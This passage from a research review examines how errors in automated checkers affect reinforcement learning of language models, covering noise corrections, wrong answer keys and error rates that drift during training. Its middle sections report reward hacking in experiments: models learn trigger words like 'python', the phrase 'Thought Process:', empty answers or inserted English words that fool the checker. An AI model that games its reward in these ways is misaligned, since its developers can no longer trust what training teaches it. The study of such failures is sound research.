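The gains with Dr. GRPO and the same reward models ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. The largest gain came with AceMath-7B-RM, which rejects 39% of good answers but passes only 2% of bad ones. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model passed 53% of bad answers. Correcting for this raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

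The experimenters measured the error rates in these tests on a fifth of the training questions. They made wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number. Such answers may be easier or harder for a reward model to reject than the language model's real mistakes, so the measured rates may not have matched the error rates during training.

Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Cai and colleagues, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected good answers in certain formats. A small language model rechecked about 10% of the rejected answers to estimate b during training. With real checkers, the gains were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The first result shows that a correction can help even when errors depend on format, a case its theory doesn't allow for.

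*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares a noise correction with a more selective method under five patterns of error. The correction's accuracy varied little. It was 72.4% when both kinds of error were equally common, 71.6% when errors depended on confidence, and 71.3% when two checkers made correlated errors. The selective method used fewer but more reliable verdicts, covering about 40% of cases compared with more than 80% for the correction, and scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher under every pattern.

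There is less evidence for training on preferences. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors in people's comparisons depended on features of the options. A leading noise-robust method got much worse in some settings, and a method with no explicit correction often did better.

### False positives that a model learns to trigger

All of these corrections assume that the model can't influence the checker's mistakes. Egashira and colleagues dropped this assumption in a simple setting, training models to add and subtract decimals. They added one specific fault at a time to a correct checker and tracked the true accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B over 500 training steps.

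Moderate random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker also passed every answer that contained a certain word, final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The word also changed the rest of the models' answers. With "Certainly", they wrote mostly correct reasoning after a polite opening, and learning stalled once nearly every answer passed. With "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output, so training rewarded a habit that led to wrong answers.

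Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a correct checker. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value did no harm, because the correct verdicts made the model less likely to produce them before it could learn to exploit them.

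A trigger can ruin training even if J is close to 1 at the start. Suppose 1% of bad answers contain the trigger and the checker makes no other mistakes, so that a = 0.01 and J = 0.99. This J is an average over answers without the trigger, which the checker judges perfectly, and answers with it, which all pass, so that J = 0 for them. As the model learns to use the trigger, more of its answers fall into the group where J = 0.

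Updating the average rate doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 90% of bad answers now contain the trigger, and the correction uses the true rates, a = 0.9 and b = 0. The corrected reward is 1 for a pass and −9 for a fail. Bad answers average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 and good ones average 1, as the theory requires. But a bad answer gets 1 with the trigger and −9 without it, so adding the trigger raises its reward by 10, compared with 1 under the uncorrected verdicts.

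Given the trigger itself, a learner could ignore the verdicts on answers that contain it and train only on verdicts that carry information. Knowing a and b isn't enough, because they don't show which answers the errors affect.

Real checkers have such triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run judged by a language model in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge marked correct. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge marked correct.

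Models don't exploit every false positive, however. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment with incomplete tests for Python problems. The tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems was almost the same as with stricter tests, and the effect didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

False negatives are usually less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues built an extreme checker that rejected every answer in English. At the start b was close to 1, so J was close to zero and the theory of random errors would predict almost no learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both models learned the task, but they also learned these unwanted habits.

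A model can't recover in this way if it can't avoid the error. If a checker rejects every answer to questions on one subject, the model can't learn anything from the checker's feedback on that subject, and no correction can change that.

*TinyV* repairs individual verdicts rather than correcting for their average error. It uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% longer. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues also rechecks answers, but it uses the results to estimate an average error rate, whereas *TinyV* can restore the reward for a particular answer in an unusual format. The small model can also accept wrong answers, and the rate at which it does so is unreported.

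### Wrong answers in the key

A checker that compares answers perfectly can still be wrong if its answer key is wrong. Earlier work had found that models learn almost as well from keys filled with a model's own mistakes as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied such keys. They rechecked the earlier dataset and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right.

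They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A model trained on keys made of random numbers did even worse, ending below its starting accuracy.

They then trained on data with half of the keys wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rates. They also tested four other methods meant to make training more stable or less biased. No method beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

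Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 but the answer key says 15, the model's most common wrong answer. Then 15 passes, while 12 and every other answer fail. If 40% of the model's wrong answers to such questions match the key, a is 0.4, b is 1 and J is −0.4. On questions with correct keys, J is 1. If the two kinds of question are equally common and otherwise alike, the average rates are a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so J = 0.3.

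These averages are accurate, but they describe neither kind of question. A correction based on them changes the size of the updates on both kinds but still teaches the model to answer 15. Even if the learner were told that this particular key was wrong, it could only rule out 15 and couldn't distinguish 12 from 17, because both always fail.

Zhu and Kang also found that the model received 149% more reward when trained on its own mistakes than when trained on correct answer keys. It already tended to give those wrong answers, so it produced them easily, and training did little to push it toward better ones.

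Lv and colleagues also inverted verdicts for whole questions at a time, but this did less damage. One likely reason is that inverting a verdict rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a plausible but wrong answer key rewards the same mistake each time.

Zhu and Kang found similar results with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five large models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help, and on one model it did much worse than ordinary GRPO.

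### Why measured error rates go out of date

Training changes which answers a model writes, so if a checker's errors depend on anything besides correctness, its average error rates can change even though the checker stays the same.

This can happen without exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of questions but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If 90% of a model's correct answers are to easy questions and 10% are to hard ones, the false-negative rate is about 5%. If the model improves until half of its correct answers are to hard questions, the rate rises to about 25%.

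Exploitation can change the rates much faster. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one. The false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and learning stalled. They then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only answers on one side of the correct value. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse final results, probably because it taught the models to over- or underestimate.

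Measuring the rates again on the model's current answers would reveal such changes. It would also help with errors that only become more or less common, such as those on hard questions, especially if the developer measured the rates separately for each difficulty level. If a trigger causes the errors, the developer would need to find out what the wrongly accepted answers have in common.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. These models had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker passed everything and nearly all the useful feedback came from the correct one.
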